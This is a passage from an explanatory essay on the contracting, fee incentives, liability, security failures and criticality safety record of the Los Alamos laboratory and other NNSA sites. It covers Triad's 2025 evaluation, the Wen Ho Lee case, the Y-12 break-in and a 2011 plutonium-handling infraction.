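The parties settled these amounts when Triad won the contract and do not renegotiate them each year, so Triad earns no extra fee on its main work by letting costs rise. The laboratory has grown much faster than forecast, which has made the fee small relative to the $4.2 billion that NNSA committed that year, although some of that money was for projects with separate fees.

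Each year, NNSA issues a plan that sets out what it will judge. The 2025 Performance Evaluation and Measurement Plan (NNSA, 2024) splits the award fee among six goals. NNSA gives Triad feedback twice a year, and Triad submits a self-assessment at the end. A federal "fee determining official", acting alone, then has until 15 December to decide the amount. Triad cannot earn back the lost portion in a later year.

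| Rating | Share of award fee | Balance of the year's work |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 91–100% | Accomplishments significantly outweigh very minor issues |
| Very Good | 76–90% | Accomplishments greatly outweigh issues |
| Good | 51–75% | Accomplishments slightly outweigh issues |
| Satisfactory | Up to 50% | Issues slightly outweigh accomplishments |
| Unsatisfactory | 0% | Issues significantly outweigh accomplishments |

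This scale is demanding on paper. The plan defines an accomplishment as something that exceeds standards or expectations, so an operator that did only what the contract required could hardly expect a rating above Satisfactory.

To convert ratings into a fee, NNSA multiplies the money attached to each goal by the percentage it awards for that goal, then adds the results. The official can set a fee that differs from this total. A serious safety or security event can also limit the ratings for every goal, though a good response may reduce the effect.

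### The 2025 evaluation

NNSA gave Triad an overall rating of Very Good for the year to September 2025. The last column below multiplies the two before it.

| Goal | Award fee available | Rating | Award fee earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | $9.96 million | Very Good, 90% | $8.96 million |
| Global nuclear security | $2.85 million | Excellent, 93% | $2.65 million |
| Science and technology | $2.85 million | Excellent, 98% | $2.79 million |
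| Safety, security and business operations | $4.27 million | Very Good, 85% | $3.63 million |
| Construction and infrastructure | $4.27 million | Good, 75% | $3.20 million |
| Leadership | $4.27 million | Excellent, 93% | $3.97 million |
| Total | $28.46 million | Very Good, 89% | $25.2 million |

With the fixed fee, Triad made about $47.5 million. Everything NNSA found wrong with its year cost it a little over $3 million.

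Many high-priority construction projects ran late and over budget, and NNSA complained of "a lack of urgency" in some cases. Triad lost about $1.1 million on the goal covering these projects. Staff suffered electrical shocks, and there were repeated breaches of the gloves they use to handle plutonium. After one electrical incident, Triad found and corrected 534 problems with electrical cords during inspections. The goal that covers safety also covers security, accounting, legal work and computing, and Triad lost about $640,000 on that goal as a whole.

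The leadership rating is the hardest to reconcile with the scale's definitions. Triad scored 93%, which counts as Excellent and is supposed to mean "very minor issues, if any". Yet NNSA wrote that a lack of continuous management attention had made it difficult to fix weaknesses that cut across the laboratory. It also wrote that Triad had been slow to tell local federal officials about drones over the site, an impaired security officer and unplanned releases that had to be reported to the state environment department.

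Triad also delivered its first war-ready plutonium pit almost three months early and restored a plutonium recycling process that PF-4, the plutonium facility, had lost in 2013. The evaluation doesn't show how NNSA weighed these achievements against an electric shock, since the plan has no formula for doing so.

According to Exchange Monitor's *Most NNSA primes get high performance marks for fiscal 2025*, the operators of six of NNSA's eight sites earned between 91% and 92% of their award fees. Triad's 89% was the lowest overall percentage listed, and the gap between it and the highest would have been worth less than $1 million at Los Alamos. Savannah River's operator did much worse on the part of its fee that depends on clearly defined milestones, earning about $13 million of a possible $32 million. Milestones are harder to grade generously, but they also give an operator a reason to neglect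 work that no milestone covers.

Clause I-21 gives NNSA a stronger tool than the yearly rating by making the fee conditional on safe and secure work. In DOE's standard version of this clause, the worst kind of failure can cost an operator between 26% and 100% of the fee it would otherwise have earned, and lesser failures cost less. Los Alamos National Security (LANS), Triad's predecessor, lost part of even its fixed fee for 2014, the year of the radiation release at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant. An operator can therefore lose much of its fee after a disaster, but it loses little in an ordinary bad year.

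Defense Daily's *NNSA Should Approach Contracting Differently, Pappano Says* reported that Scott Pappano, NNSA's second-highest official, contrasted M&O contracts with his earlier experience in shipbuilding, which he called "very much a fee driven kind of contracting relationship". He said he was a fan of the M&O contracts but was also considering contracting differently.

### What happened when the fee went up

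The operator's fee rose steeply in 2006 and fell in 2018. These figures are not adjusted for inflation, and the first two are approximate.

| Operator | Yearly fee | Type |
|---|---|---|
| University of California | Roughly $8 million in its last years alone | Non-profit |
| LANS | Up to about $79 million when it won the contract | For-profit |
| Triad | Up to $40.8 million in its first year and $50.8 million in 2025 | Non-profit |

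The theory in 2006 was that industrial partners with money at risk would bring discipline to Los Alamos after a university's loose management. Defense Daily's *Returning Nuke Weapons Lab to Non-Profit Structure Key in Big Contract Win* reported that, twelve years later, an executive of the same university described removing the profit-seeking mindset as key to its staying at the laboratory. The executive was not a neutral judge, because the university had belonged to the for-profit team throughout and was explaining why its new bid had won.

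The record gives some support to the critics of profit. LANS had a fee several times the university's and still lost the contract after safety failures that shut PF-4 and the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant. Defense Daily's *GAO Finds That Los Alamos Safety Culture ‘Needs Improvement,’ According To NNSA* covers a GAO review which found that the laboratory has become a little safer under Triad, though NNSA thinks there is more to do. But the university, which had a tiny fee and no shareholders, had also run into serious trouble before 2006.

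Comparing three operators at one site cannot settle the question. The University of California was part of all three, so there is no period without it to compare. Each change of operator also brought new partners and managers, and over the same years the laboratory took on more pit production and a much larger budget. Any of these changes could have affected safety. The move back to a non-profit also did not restore the old arrangement, because Triad's fee is still several times what the university used to get.

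Livermore's record makes it harder to blame the failures at Los Alamos simply on profit. A for-profit consortium led by the same university and Bechtel took over the lab in October 2007 and still holds the contract. Tri-Valley CAREs' *What NNSA’s FY 2025 Performance Evaluation Report Tells Us About Lawrence Livermore*, a critical account by a local watchdog group, puts the consortium's award for 2025 at roughly $46.6 million out of $51.1 million, very close to what Triad earned from both parts of its fee. If profit had ruined Los Alamos, one would expect it to have done more damage at Livermore. But Livermore handles much less plutonium, and its operator has had fewer chances to fail in the way LANS did.

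### Fines for breaking nuclear safety rules

DOE can cut a contractor's fee under the contract, but it can also impose a civil penalty, which is a punishment under public law that DOE cannot reimburse. Section 234A of the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress added in 1988, lets DOE fine the contractors it indemnifies when they, their subcontractors or their suppliers break its nuclear safety rules. The original maximum was $100,000 per violation, with each day of a continuing violation counting separately. Inflation adjustments have since more than doubled that maximum.

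For the first seventeen years, this power did not apply to the University of California, which operated Los Alamos. The 1988 law exempted several institutions by name, including the university for its three DOE laboratories and Battelle for Pacific Northwest. DOE also automatically waived penalties for other non-profit educational institutions. DOE could publish a finding that the university had broken a rule and say what the fine would have been, but it could not collect the money.

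Supporters of the exemption argued that a university had little to gain from the work and might give up the contract if it had to pay fines out of its own funds. Opponents argued that plutonium is just as dangerous when a non-profit handles it. Congress largely accepted the opponents' argument in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which repealed the exemptions for new contracts but limited a non-profit's total penalties to the fees paid under the contract within a one-year period.

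LANS signed its contract in December 2005 and was a for-profit company, so it had neither the exemption nor the limit. Triad has the limit, which on the 2025 figures would cap its fines at about $47.5 million for the year. That is a large sum, but the fines would not put the endowments and other assets of Triad's three members at risk. For a smaller set of rules on ordinary workplace safety, the law also requires DOE to choose between a fine and a fee cut for the same violation. Separate provisions cover fines for losing classified information.

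### Who pays for a nuclear accident

Liability for a large release of radiation would frighten any bidder. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires DOE to indemnify its contractors against legal liability to the public for a nuclear accident. If people near Los Alamos sued over a plutonium release and won, the government would pay in Triad's place. The indemnity also covers subcontractors, suppliers and anyone else who might be liable. Congress set the limit at $10 billion in 2005, adjusted for inflation since, and in 2024 it extended the scheme to 2065.

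DOE's promise to indemnify the contractor holds even if the contractor was grossly negligent. The Los Alamos contract has a second indemnity, under a law that lets agencies make exceptional promises for national defence, which covers some unusually hazardous risks that fall outside Price-Anderson. The standard clause for this kind of indemnity excludes wilful misconduct and bad faith by the contractor's principal officials.

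Critics object that people take less care when someone else pays for their mistakes. An ordinary chemical company that might poison a town has to buy insurance, and the insurer inspects the plant and charges more if it looks dangerous. A DOE contractor has no such insurer. It can save money or meet a deadline by skimping on safety, while the public pays for the rare catastrophe that results.

Defenders reply that no competent operator would bid without the indemnity. Triad can make about $50 million a year, and one accident could cost billions. No private insurer would sell enough cover for secret weapons work at a price that left the fee worth having. DuPont built and ran the wartime plutonium plant at Hanford for a one-dollar fee, but still insisted that the government carry the risk. Without an indemnity, the government might attract only companies with little to lose, which would declare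 bankruptcy after an accident and leave the victims with nothing.

The reply is persuasive about catastrophes. Liability beyond what a company owns cannot deter it further, and Triad was set up for a single contract. Its three parent organisations guarantee its performance, so they would have more to fear without the indemnity, but they would also be the first to decline the work. The reply is less persuasive about why the contractor should bear none of the loss. Congress could have made operators pay the first part of any loss, perhaps a year's fee, before the indemnity applied. Instead it created fines under section 234A, in the same 1988 law that renewed the indemnity. The limit it later set on fines for non-profits makes them much like such a payment, except that DOE has to decide to impose them.

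### Claims over other kinds of harm

Most injuries around a laboratory do not involve radiation. A contractor that runs over a pedestrian or lets a chemical tank leak can be sued under state law. Contractors often argue that they should share the government's legal protection because they were doing its work. The Supreme Court narrowed that defense twice in 2026.

The first case concerned GEO Group, which runs an immigration detention centre in Colorado. Detainees sued it over forced labour and pay of a dollar a day. GEO relied on *Yearsley*, a 1940 decision that protects contractors who carry out work the government has lawfully authorised and directed. When the trial judge refused to apply *Yearsley*, GEO tried to appeal at once. In the Supreme Court's *The GEO Group, Inc. v. Alejandro Menocal* (2026), Justice Kagan wrote that *Yearsley* provides a defence to liability but no immunity from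 suit, so GEO must wait for a final judgment to appeal.

All nine justices agreed on the result and seven joined the opinion, according to FBT Gibbons' *A Shield, Not an Escape Hatch*. In practice, a contractor that loses this argument early must go through a trial or pay to settle. The Court also wrote that *Yearsley* "will never shield unlawful conduct", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Justices Nix Fast Appeal in GEO $1-Per-Day Forced Labor Case*.

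The second ruling matters more for a laboratory. Fluor, a military contractor, had hired Ahmad Nayeb to work at an American base in Afghanistan, where he carried out a suicide bombing in 2016. Winston Hencely, a soldier wounded in the attack, sued Fluor for negligence under South Carolina law. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) explains that the question was whether to extend *Boyle*, a 1988 decision that protects some contractors from state-law claims.

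In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), six Supreme Court justices let Hencely's suit go ahead. According to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Hencely v. Fluor Corp., et al*, the *Boyle* protection applies only where the government directed the contractor to do the very thing the claim is about. The military had not authorised the conduct Hencely complained of, and some of it went against military instructions.

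An M&O contractor gets many instructions but usually decides how to carry them out. Triad would have a good defence if DOE ordered it to drive a chemical shipment along a particular road and the choice of road caused the harm, but none if its driver was speeding. Many real cases would fall between these two, because a DOE directive may require a result and leave the method open. Neither ruling concerned a laboratory, but a future case involving Fluor might, since NNSA (2019) lists one of its subsidiaries among the companies supporting Triad at Los Alamos.

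Losing such a suit might still cost the operator very little. Under DOE's standard insurance clause for M&O contracts, the department reimburses the operator for liabilities to third parties that insurance does not cover. The main exceptions are liabilities caused by managers' bad faith, wilful misconduct or failure to use prudent business judgment. When an ordinary employee's carelessness injures someone, taxpayers therefore generally pay the compensation.

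### Replacing the operator

Losing the contract is the only penalty that clearly exceeds a year's fee. If LANS had kept Los Alamos for the eight years its contract still allowed, it would have made roughly $400 million, at about $50 million a year. That is more than a hundred times what Triad gave up in 2025.

The government has used this sanction twice at Los Alamos. In 2003, after investigations into missing property and misused purchasing cards exposed weak management, the energy secretary, Spencer Abraham, announced that the University of California would have to compete when its contract expired. Congress backed him by requiring competition at several laboratories whose operators had never had to compete. Two serious teams bid in 2005. The University of California and Bechtel won, beating the University of Texas and Lockheed Martin, which then ran Sandia.

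Good ratings could earn LANS extra years on its contract, known as award term, and bad ratings could stop it from earning more. For 2014 NNSA also took back extra time that LANS had already earned, according to NNSA's index of contract documents. By December 2015 LANS could no longer earn extensions, and NNSA announced a new competition. The University of Texas prepared to bid again, and the two main LANS partners competed on opposing teams.

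Both times, the new operator offered jobs to existing staff below the top managers, and most of the workforce stayed. Replacing the operator therefore punishes the parent organisations and a few dozen executives. The technicians, supervisors and habits that produced the accidents mostly remain, and the new managers have to change those habits.

The threat of losing its contract disciplines an operator only to the extent that the operator expects NNSA to carry it out. NNSA added Triad's five option years all at once, giving up the chance to make Triad earn each one. Honeywell's uncontested extension at Sandia probably didn't worry anyone at Los Alamos either. NNSA decides whether to compete a contract by asking whether competition would bring a "meaningful improvement in cost or performance", according to its *System of Management and Operating Contracts*. The test is sensible, but it considers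 future gains, so an operator with a poor record can avoid competition if nobody better is likely to bid.

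## The security record

The government pays laboratory operators partly to keep nuclear secrets. Operators have repeatedly failed at this, but in several of the worst cases federal officials ran the safeguard that failed or knew it was weak.

### How the laboratories protect secrets

Anyone who works with nuclear weapons data needs a security clearance, which the government grants after investigating the person's background. Laboratories divide secret work into compartments and admit cleared staff only to those they need for their jobs. They also keep classified computers on networks separate from the internet. Armed guards, fences and alarms protect the buildings.

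Fences and guards have usually been the strongest part of the laboratories' security. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1999), a group of outside advisers that reviewed the weapons laboratories, found only a few cases in which an outsider could have forced a way in. If anything, the sites had too many guns, with Los Alamos owning more than four for each armed officer. But a foreign agent could apply for a visitor's pass and talk to a scientist. About 7,600 foreign scientists visited the weapons laboratories in 1998, a third of them from countries that DOE considered an intelligence threat.

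Clearances take time, and in the late 1980s DOE had a backlog of more than 120,000 background investigations. Delays like this tempt people to skip procedures. One nuclear facility gave a person under investigation the top clearance just to avoid the paperwork for a visit. Another laboratory cleared more than 2,000 employees who had no need to see classified information.

Clearances also shrink the pool of recruits, because they are generally limited to US citizens. By 1995, non-citizens were earning 40% of the science and engineering doctorates at American universities. The number of good candidates the laboratories lose this way is hard to estimate, since many never apply. An AI developer with a large foreign-born staff would face the same problem immediately under these rules.

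### Spies at wartime Los Alamos

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist and British citizen, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. He had come to Los Alamos in 1944 with a group of British scientists, and the Americans relied on Britain's assurance that he was not a security risk. He confessed in 1950 and went to prison in Britain.

Two other spies at the laboratory were David Greenglass, an Army machinist, and Theodore Hall, a young physicist from Harvard. Greenglass went to prison, but the government never prosecuted Hall. The University of California was the civilian employer at Los Alamos, but the Army controlled security, so these cases are weak evidence of how well a contractor guards secrets. Congress had already tightened the rules before Fuchs confessed, through the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which required an FBI investigation before anyone could see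 restricted nuclear data.

### The case against Wen Ho Lee

In 1995 an American intelligence agency obtained a secret Chinese document that described seven US warheads. Investigators opened an inquiry into only one of them, the W-88, a warhead for submarine missiles. According to *Assessments*, by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, they looked only at bomb designers at the national laboratories, although the military, other parts of DOE and private companies had held the same information for more than a decade.

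Suspicion fell on Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born engineer at Los Alamos. The laboratory fired him in March 1999, and in December prosecutors charged him with 59 counts of mishandling classified information. They never charged him with espionage, as the Los Angeles Times' *Lee's Detention Ran Counter to U.S. Values, Clinton Says* pointed out. Lee spent nine months in jail awaiting trial. The case weakened in August 2000, when the lead FBI agent admitted giving inaccurate testimony at an earlier bail hearing.

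On 13 September 2000, Lee pleaded guilty to one count, and the government dropped the other 58. He admitted in court that in 1994 he had used an unsecured computer to copy a defence file onto a tape, which he then kept outside the restricted area of the weapons design division, knowing this was forbidden. Under the plea agreement, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico's *Transcript of Proceedings* (2000), Lee would also explain under oath what he had done with seven tapes, and answer the government's questions for ten days, six hours a day.

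Judge James Parker sentenced Lee to 278 days, one less than he had already served, and apologised for the "unfair manner" in which the executive branch had held him. Parker said the country's top decision-makers had "embarrassed our entire nation", according to ABC News' *Wen Ho Lee Freed After Guilty Plea*. FBI director Louis Freeh defended the plea deal in *Statement by FBI Director Louis J. Freeh Concerning Wen Ho Lee Case*, arguing that it gave the government its best chance to find out what had happened to the nuclear codes Lee had copied.

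Both men had a point. Lee broke a serious rule, and the government had good reason to want the tapes accounted for. But it treated him as a spy without enough evidence to charge him with espionage.

The university ran the computers at Los Alamos, but DOE had known about the kind of weakness Lee exploited since 1986, eight years before he made his tape. That year, DOE inspectors warned that users at one weapons laboratory could move classified files from the secure part of a computer system to the open part without detection.

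### The Rudman report

President Clinton asked the Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board to examine the laboratories in March 1999, as the Lee affair became public. Warren Rudman, a former senator, chaired the panel, which interviewed more than 100 witnesses in three months. Its report praised the laboratories' science but called DOE's record on secrecy the worst its members had ever encountered.

The panel blamed the way DOE was organised more than any one operator. Sandia answered to nine different DOE security offices. When the panel asked senior officials whom they reported to, the usual answer was "It depends." Security chiefs had little control over their budgets. There had been nine energy secretaries in 22 years, and they rarely stayed long enough to finish a reform, so officials who disliked a change could wait for the next secretary.

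DOE's response to a direct order from the president supports this diagnosis. In February 1998, Clinton told DOE to rebuild its defences against foreign spies, and the department took more than a year to send the laboratories a plan. Some officials refused to help, saying it wouldn't work.

The panel also criticised the attitudes of the scientists, some of whom thought administrators did not understand the work well enough to judge its risks. Those scientists may sometimes have been right, but physicists are not necessarily good judges of how foreign intelligence services operate.

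Rudman's panel proposed that Congress either make the weapons programme a semi-autonomous agency inside DOE or take it out of the department. The panel cited NASA and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, as organisations that combined good science with respectable security, and called the contrast with DOE "a controlled experiment of a sort". But the comparison was not controlled, because the agencies held different secrets and did different work. A contractor also runs NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, so even a fair comparison would not have shown that federal staff keep secrets better than contractors do.

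Energy Secretary Bill Richardson had already begun his own reforms and assured Americans that their nuclear secrets were safe. Rudman replied that someone could still copy classified data onto a disk "and walk out the door", the Los Angeles Times (1999) reported. Congress sided with Rudman and chose the first option, passing the law that created NNSA that autumn. The agency opened in March 2000. Under the law, NNSA's staff and contractors answered only to NNSA's leadership and the Energy Secretary within DOE. The law also let DOE fine contractors for breaking the rules on classified information.

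This dealt with the confused chain of command but could do less about attitudes, which the panel had considered at least as important. Fourteen years later, Norman Augustine, who co-chaired another review for Congress, said that the "NNSA experiment" had failed (Schneider and Jacobson, 2014, *Governance Panel to Congress*). In 2020 the National Academies found that management had since improved but that the progress was fragile. By one count, there had been more than 50 studies of the same problems.

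### Disks, drives and papers

NNSA was about two months old when Los Alamos discovered that two hard drives were missing from a vault in the weapons design division. The drives held secret information for the team that responds to nuclear emergencies. Staff took weeks to tell senior officials. In June 2000 searchers found the drives behind a photocopier, and investigators never established how they got there. The laboratory was responsible for the vault and had no record of who had taken the drives.

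In late 2003, Los Alamos held more than 80,000 classified disks, removable drives and similar storage items. In July 2004, two disks appeared to be missing, and around the same time a laser partly blinded a student who was not wearing eye protection. Laboratory officials believed that employees had tried to cover up both incidents. On 16 July, the director suspended all but critical work across the laboratory.

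According to AP's *Los Alamos Shutdown Costly*, an investigation later established that the two disks had never existed, and the laboratory admitted that it might have solved the mystery quickly if two employees had not "falsified" an inventory sheet.

Los Alamos took much longer to restart its work than to stop it. GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005) describes how managers and federal officials sorted the laboratory's work into 384 activities and reviewed each before it could resume.

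| Risk | Activities | Example | When almost all had resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 341 | Office work | Mid-August 2004 |
| Moderate | 25 | Light laboratory work | November 2004 |
| High | 18 | Nuclear materials, classified disks | February 2005 |

Some urgent, hazardous work continued throughout under special supervision, and did not return to normal until May 2005.

Los Alamos put the cost of the stoppage at $121 million and NNSA at up to $370 million, or between 6% and 19% of a year's operating costs. The estimates differ so much because nobody recorded how employees spent their time. Los Alamos estimated the share of each unit's work that had stopped and left out most of the support costs. NNSA counted a whole unit as idle until its last activity restarted, even if most of its staff were back at work. GAO judged the Los Alamos figure too low, and NNSA admitted that its own was too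 high.

The security measure at Los Alamos also disrupted work at other sites. Sandia could not make 300 components for nuclear weapons because Los Alamos could not supply a part. The Pantex plant in Texas waited three to six months longer for studies of the hazards of handling two weapons, mainly because the data were on disks that nobody could use.

The shutdown is the best available, though imperfect, measure of what a security failure can cost. It was also about safety, and the reviews found more than 3,400 problems, some of which needed fixing anyway. Almost all the delayed programmes had recovered by the end of September 2005. The cost also doesn't measure how many scientists left or decided not to come.

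NNSA reimbursed the university for almost all of the cost, and was still disputing $14.3 million when GAO reported. GAO considered the reimbursement reasonable because the contract allowed the operator to stop work for safety or security. It was more worried that the next contract would let an operator earn an extra year with a score of 85%, while Sandia's operator needed 90%.

One useful result was that Los Alamos moved data from disks to secure networks and destroyed the disks it no longer needed. By March 2005 it had 20,000 left, in 20 central libraries where specialists counted them every day.

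This did not stop a subcontractor's employee, whose job was to scan old documents into a computer, from taking information home. In October 2006, police who had gone to a trailer in Los Alamos on another matter found classified papers and computer storage devices from the laboratory. She later pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and received probation. GAO called the case the latest in almost a decade of high-profile security incidents at Los Alamos.

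In July 2007 DOE proposed fining the University of California $3 million and LANS $300,000. It blamed the university's earlier management of the lab, which LANS had taken over four months before the police found the papers. The university's fine was more than a third of its old yearly fee, but the fine for LANS was trivial compared with the much larger fee it could earn. The head of NNSA, a federal official, had already lost his job that January over security failures.

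### The break-in at Y-12

Early on 28 July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through three fences at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee. They reached the building where the United States stores much of its highly enriched uranium, painted slogans on it and beat on the wall with a hammer. Y-12 planned to spend about $150 million on security that year.

The alarms worked, but the camera coverage and the guards' response failed. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) found that a camera covering the area had been broken for about six months. A second camera showed the activists, but the officer operating it missed them. Guards who heard the hammering assumed it was maintenance. The first officer to arrive stayed in his vehicle on the phone and noticed the activists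 only when they walked up to surrender.

Two companies shared responsibility for protecting the building. The plant's operator, Babcock & Wilcox Y-12, looked after the cameras and alarms, while WSI-Oak Ridge supplied the guards under its own contract with NNSA. The guard company had raised many concerns about new security equipment, but the operator's project manager put off dealing with many of them.

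Federal officials received a daily list of broken equipment but told the inspectors that they could no longer intervene, because NNSA had moved to a system in which contractors largely assessed themselves. If the operator had identified a fault and arranged a substitute, such as sending a guard to look, officials believed they could not insist on a repair. In their own reports to headquarters, they relied on the contractors' assessments and rated security highly.

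NNSA ordered the operator to explain why it should not lose its contract, and put the guards under the operator's control. Soon afterwards, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General, a federal inspector found a copy of the next day's security test in a guard's patrol vehicle, and officials had to rewrite the test. The guard who first reached the activists lost his job. The watchdog group POGO objected in *Guard Scapegoated in the Y-12 Security Debacle* that he was the only person punished for failures that involved much more senior people.

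The outer defences failed to stop the activists, who broke in with bolt cutters. The activists were not trying to steal uranium, and none was stolen, but the break-in was still a fair test of those defences.

### More recent threats

Foreign governments can also try to hire the people who know the secrets. Turab Lookman, a physicist at Los Alamos, pleaded guilty in 2020 to lying about his dealings with Thousand Talents, a Chinese government programme that recruits scientists working abroad. He received five years' probation and a $75,000 fine. Prosecutors did not accuse him of passing on classified information.

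DOE has a programme to spot employees who might leak or steal, but GAO reported in 2023 that seven required parts were still missing more than eight years after the programme began. DOE had also split responsibility for it between two offices, much the same fault that Rudman's panel found in 1999. By spring 2025, DOE had made some of the changes GAO wanted.

In July 2025, hackers used a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents, to break into systems at many organisations, including NNSA. DOE said the attack had affected a very small number of its systems, and there was no public sign that the hackers had taken classified information. Separate networks are meant to contain this kind of attack. Federal agencies and contractors both use SharePoint, so the flaw would have been present whether the government or a contractor employed the staff.

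### Would federal employees have kept the secrets better?

The best evidence against contractors is that the government has no useful way to punish them. A 1998 review, which Rudman's panel quoted, found no adequate way to reward or penalise a contractor's daily security "short of wholesale contract termination". An agency can discipline its own employees right away. Congress partly closed this gap by authorising fines, though the $300,000 penalty for LANS suggests these can be mild.

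Contracting also made Y-12 easier to break into, because no single manager was in charge of both the guards and the cameras. But a government can put both under one contractor, as NNSA did afterward, and it can tell its officials to insist on repairs. A federal agency could make the same mistake by splitting these duties between two of its own offices.

Federal employees have done at least as much damage elsewhere. Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Robert Hanssen of the FBI each sold secrets to Moscow for years before their arrests. In 2015, the government's personnel agency disclosed that hackers had stolen the background-investigation records of about 21.5 million people, including clearance application forms. Jack Teixeira, who posted military secrets online in 2022 and 2023, was an Air National Guardsman. Edward Snowden, however, was working for a contractor when he took files from the National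 Security Agency in 2013.

The published incidents cannot show whether federal or contract employees lose secrets at a higher rate. In 1999 DOE had about 11,000 federal employees and more than 100,000 contract employees, so if the two groups were equally careless, contract employees would cause about nine in ten of the losses. A fair comparison would require knowing how many people in each group handled secrets, and how often.

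The number of losses is just as uncertain. A successful spy may never appear in the count. Rudman's panel, whose findings were reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst* (1999), thought that thefts at the laboratories could have gone unnoticed "with relative ease". A careful laboratory can also look worse than a careless one, because it counts its disks and reports any that are missing. A known leak can be hard to trace to its source. The W-88 information could have come from a laboratory, a company or the armed forces, but investigators looked at only one of these possible sources.

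## Criticality safety at the Los Alamos plutonium facility

Preventing an accidental nuclear chain reaction at PF-4, the Los Alamos plutonium facility, depends heavily on workers obeying the limits posted beside their work. In 2011 a worker broke several limits at once for a photograph. In 2013 the laboratory's director stopped most work in the building. By then it had only a few specialists qualified to check whether the work was safe.

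### How plutonium goes critical

When a plutonium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons, which can split other nuclei. The average number of new splits that each split causes is called k-effective. If k-effective is below one, the chain reaction dies out. If it reaches one, the reaction sustains itself, and if this is unintended, it is a criticality accident. Such an accident usually causes no large explosion, but it can give people nearby a fatal dose of radiation almost instantly.

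The more plutonium there is in one place, the more likely a neutron is to hit a nucleus before it escapes. Shape matters because neutrons escape through the surface. A ball has less surface than a thin sheet of the same weight, so it goes critical more easily. Spacing matters because neutrons from one piece can split nuclei in another. Water reflects escaping neutrons back into the plutonium and slows them down, which makes them more likely to split a nucleus. Human bodies are mostly water, so a worker who reaches in to separate two pieces may at first make a chain reaction more likely.

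Instinct is a poor guide to criticality safety. Don Nichols, a former NNSA safety chief, described an operator who noticed that the liquid in a stirring machine was going critical and switched the stirrer off, which made the problem worse. *Safety problems at a Los Alamos laboratory delay U.S. nuclear warhead testing* (2017) reports his account, as part of a Center for Public Integrity series on safety at nuclear weapons sites. Science magazine also published the article.

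The first article in the series, the Center for Public Integrity's *A near-disaster at a federal nuclear weapons laboratory takes a hidden toll* (2017), reports at least 60 criticality accidents worldwide, with 21 deaths. Three of the dead worked at Los Alamos. Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin died after experiments in 1945 and 1946, and Cecil Kelley died in 1958, about 35 hours after plutonium went critical in a vat he was stirring. All three accidents happened before PF-4 opened in the late 1970s.

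### Limits at the workstation

PF-4 workers handle plutonium in gloveboxes, sealed containers with gloves fixed into the sides. Before an operation starts, specialists are supposed to evaluate it and set limits on factors such as the mass of plutonium, the volume of liquid, the type of container and the distance between items. The laboratory then posts these limits at the glovebox. DOE requires the evaluation to show that the material would stay below criticality in normal work and in any credible abnormal event, such as a fire or a water leak.

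The industry's design rule, called double contingency, is that at least two unlikely and independent things must go wrong at the same time before an accident is possible. A worker who puts one container too many in a glovebox has broken a limit, which the laboratory calls an infraction, but should still be well short of an accident. The rule works only if the errors are independent, and they may not be when a worker doesn't know what the limits are for, because that worker can break several of them within a minute.

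### The photograph

On 4 August 2011, workers at PF-4 cast plutonium into eight rods, broke them out of the mold and moved them to a glovebox. They stored four rods in canisters at each end, with a loose iron bar marking the boundary between the two groups. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Occurrence Report* (2011) describes what happened when a photographer came a week later.

The engineer in charge of the project had planned to hold up each rod for the camera herself, but a colleague started without her while she was at lunch. He was certified to handle plutonium but had no permission to use that glovebox, and he saw the posted limits but did not read them. He took the rods out of their canisters, put all eight together and used the iron bar to prop some of them up. This removed two controls that kept the rods apart and exceeded the mass limit for one location.

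He made these mistakes because he normally worked with tiny amounts of plutonium, in gloveboxes with no internal boundaries, and had never seen a spacing bar. He had also watched the casting, when all the same metal was in one place, and assumed it would be safe to bring it together again.

The engineer came in at about 2:15 p.m. and soon realised that something was wrong. The rules required everyone to stop work, stand at least 15 feet back and leave the plutonium alone until specialists had assessed it. She instead suggested that her colleague put the rods back while she made the calls. The photographer, who had finished taking pictures, left.

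Managers did little better. The engineer's supervisor told her by phone to let a casting operation in the same room finish. One technician stayed at a computer near the glovebox, unaware of the problem, and some people did not hear about it for 20 to 30 minutes. When managers finally cleared the room, two workers stayed a couple more minutes to finish the casting. The laboratory's criticality specialists arrived an hour after the engineer noticed the problem, partly because they had to walk ten minutes to a parking garage and then look for their car.

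The laboratory confirmed that the rods were safe in their restored positions. On 22 August, eleven days after the event, it stopped work at PF-4 to brief staff. Broderick and Davis (2011) had told the Safety Board of this plan in *Los Alamos Report for Week Ending August 19, 2011*. The laboratory then retrained and recertified its plutonium handlers.

### How close was it?

The Center for Public Integrity called the event a near-disaster. It reported that the worker had exceeded the posted limit by roughly 25% and that a few more rods nearby would have set off a chain reaction. Doug Bowen, then the laboratory's top criticality specialist, told the Center that the workers "got lucky", because they could easily have brought in more plutonium for the picture.

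But the limit that the rods exceeded by 25% included a safety margin. Neither the laboratory nor the Center published a k-effective for the eight rods, so how much margin remained is unknown. The same metal had been together during casting without going critical, which is mildly reassuring, but it was in a different shape then and had no hands around it to reflect neutrons.

There is also reason to worry about the margin. The specialists' calculations assumed that the rods would be in their canisters, and nobody had analysed what would happen if they were loose together on the glovebox floor. A later review by the Safety Board's staff, which the Board's chairman sent to the Energy Secretary (Winokur, 2013), found that the laboratory's analysts used a ceiling for k-effective that was not cautious enough. The photograph is therefore good evidence of failed controls and poor emergency response,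 but nobody has shown that the incident was a near-disaster.

### The specialists leave

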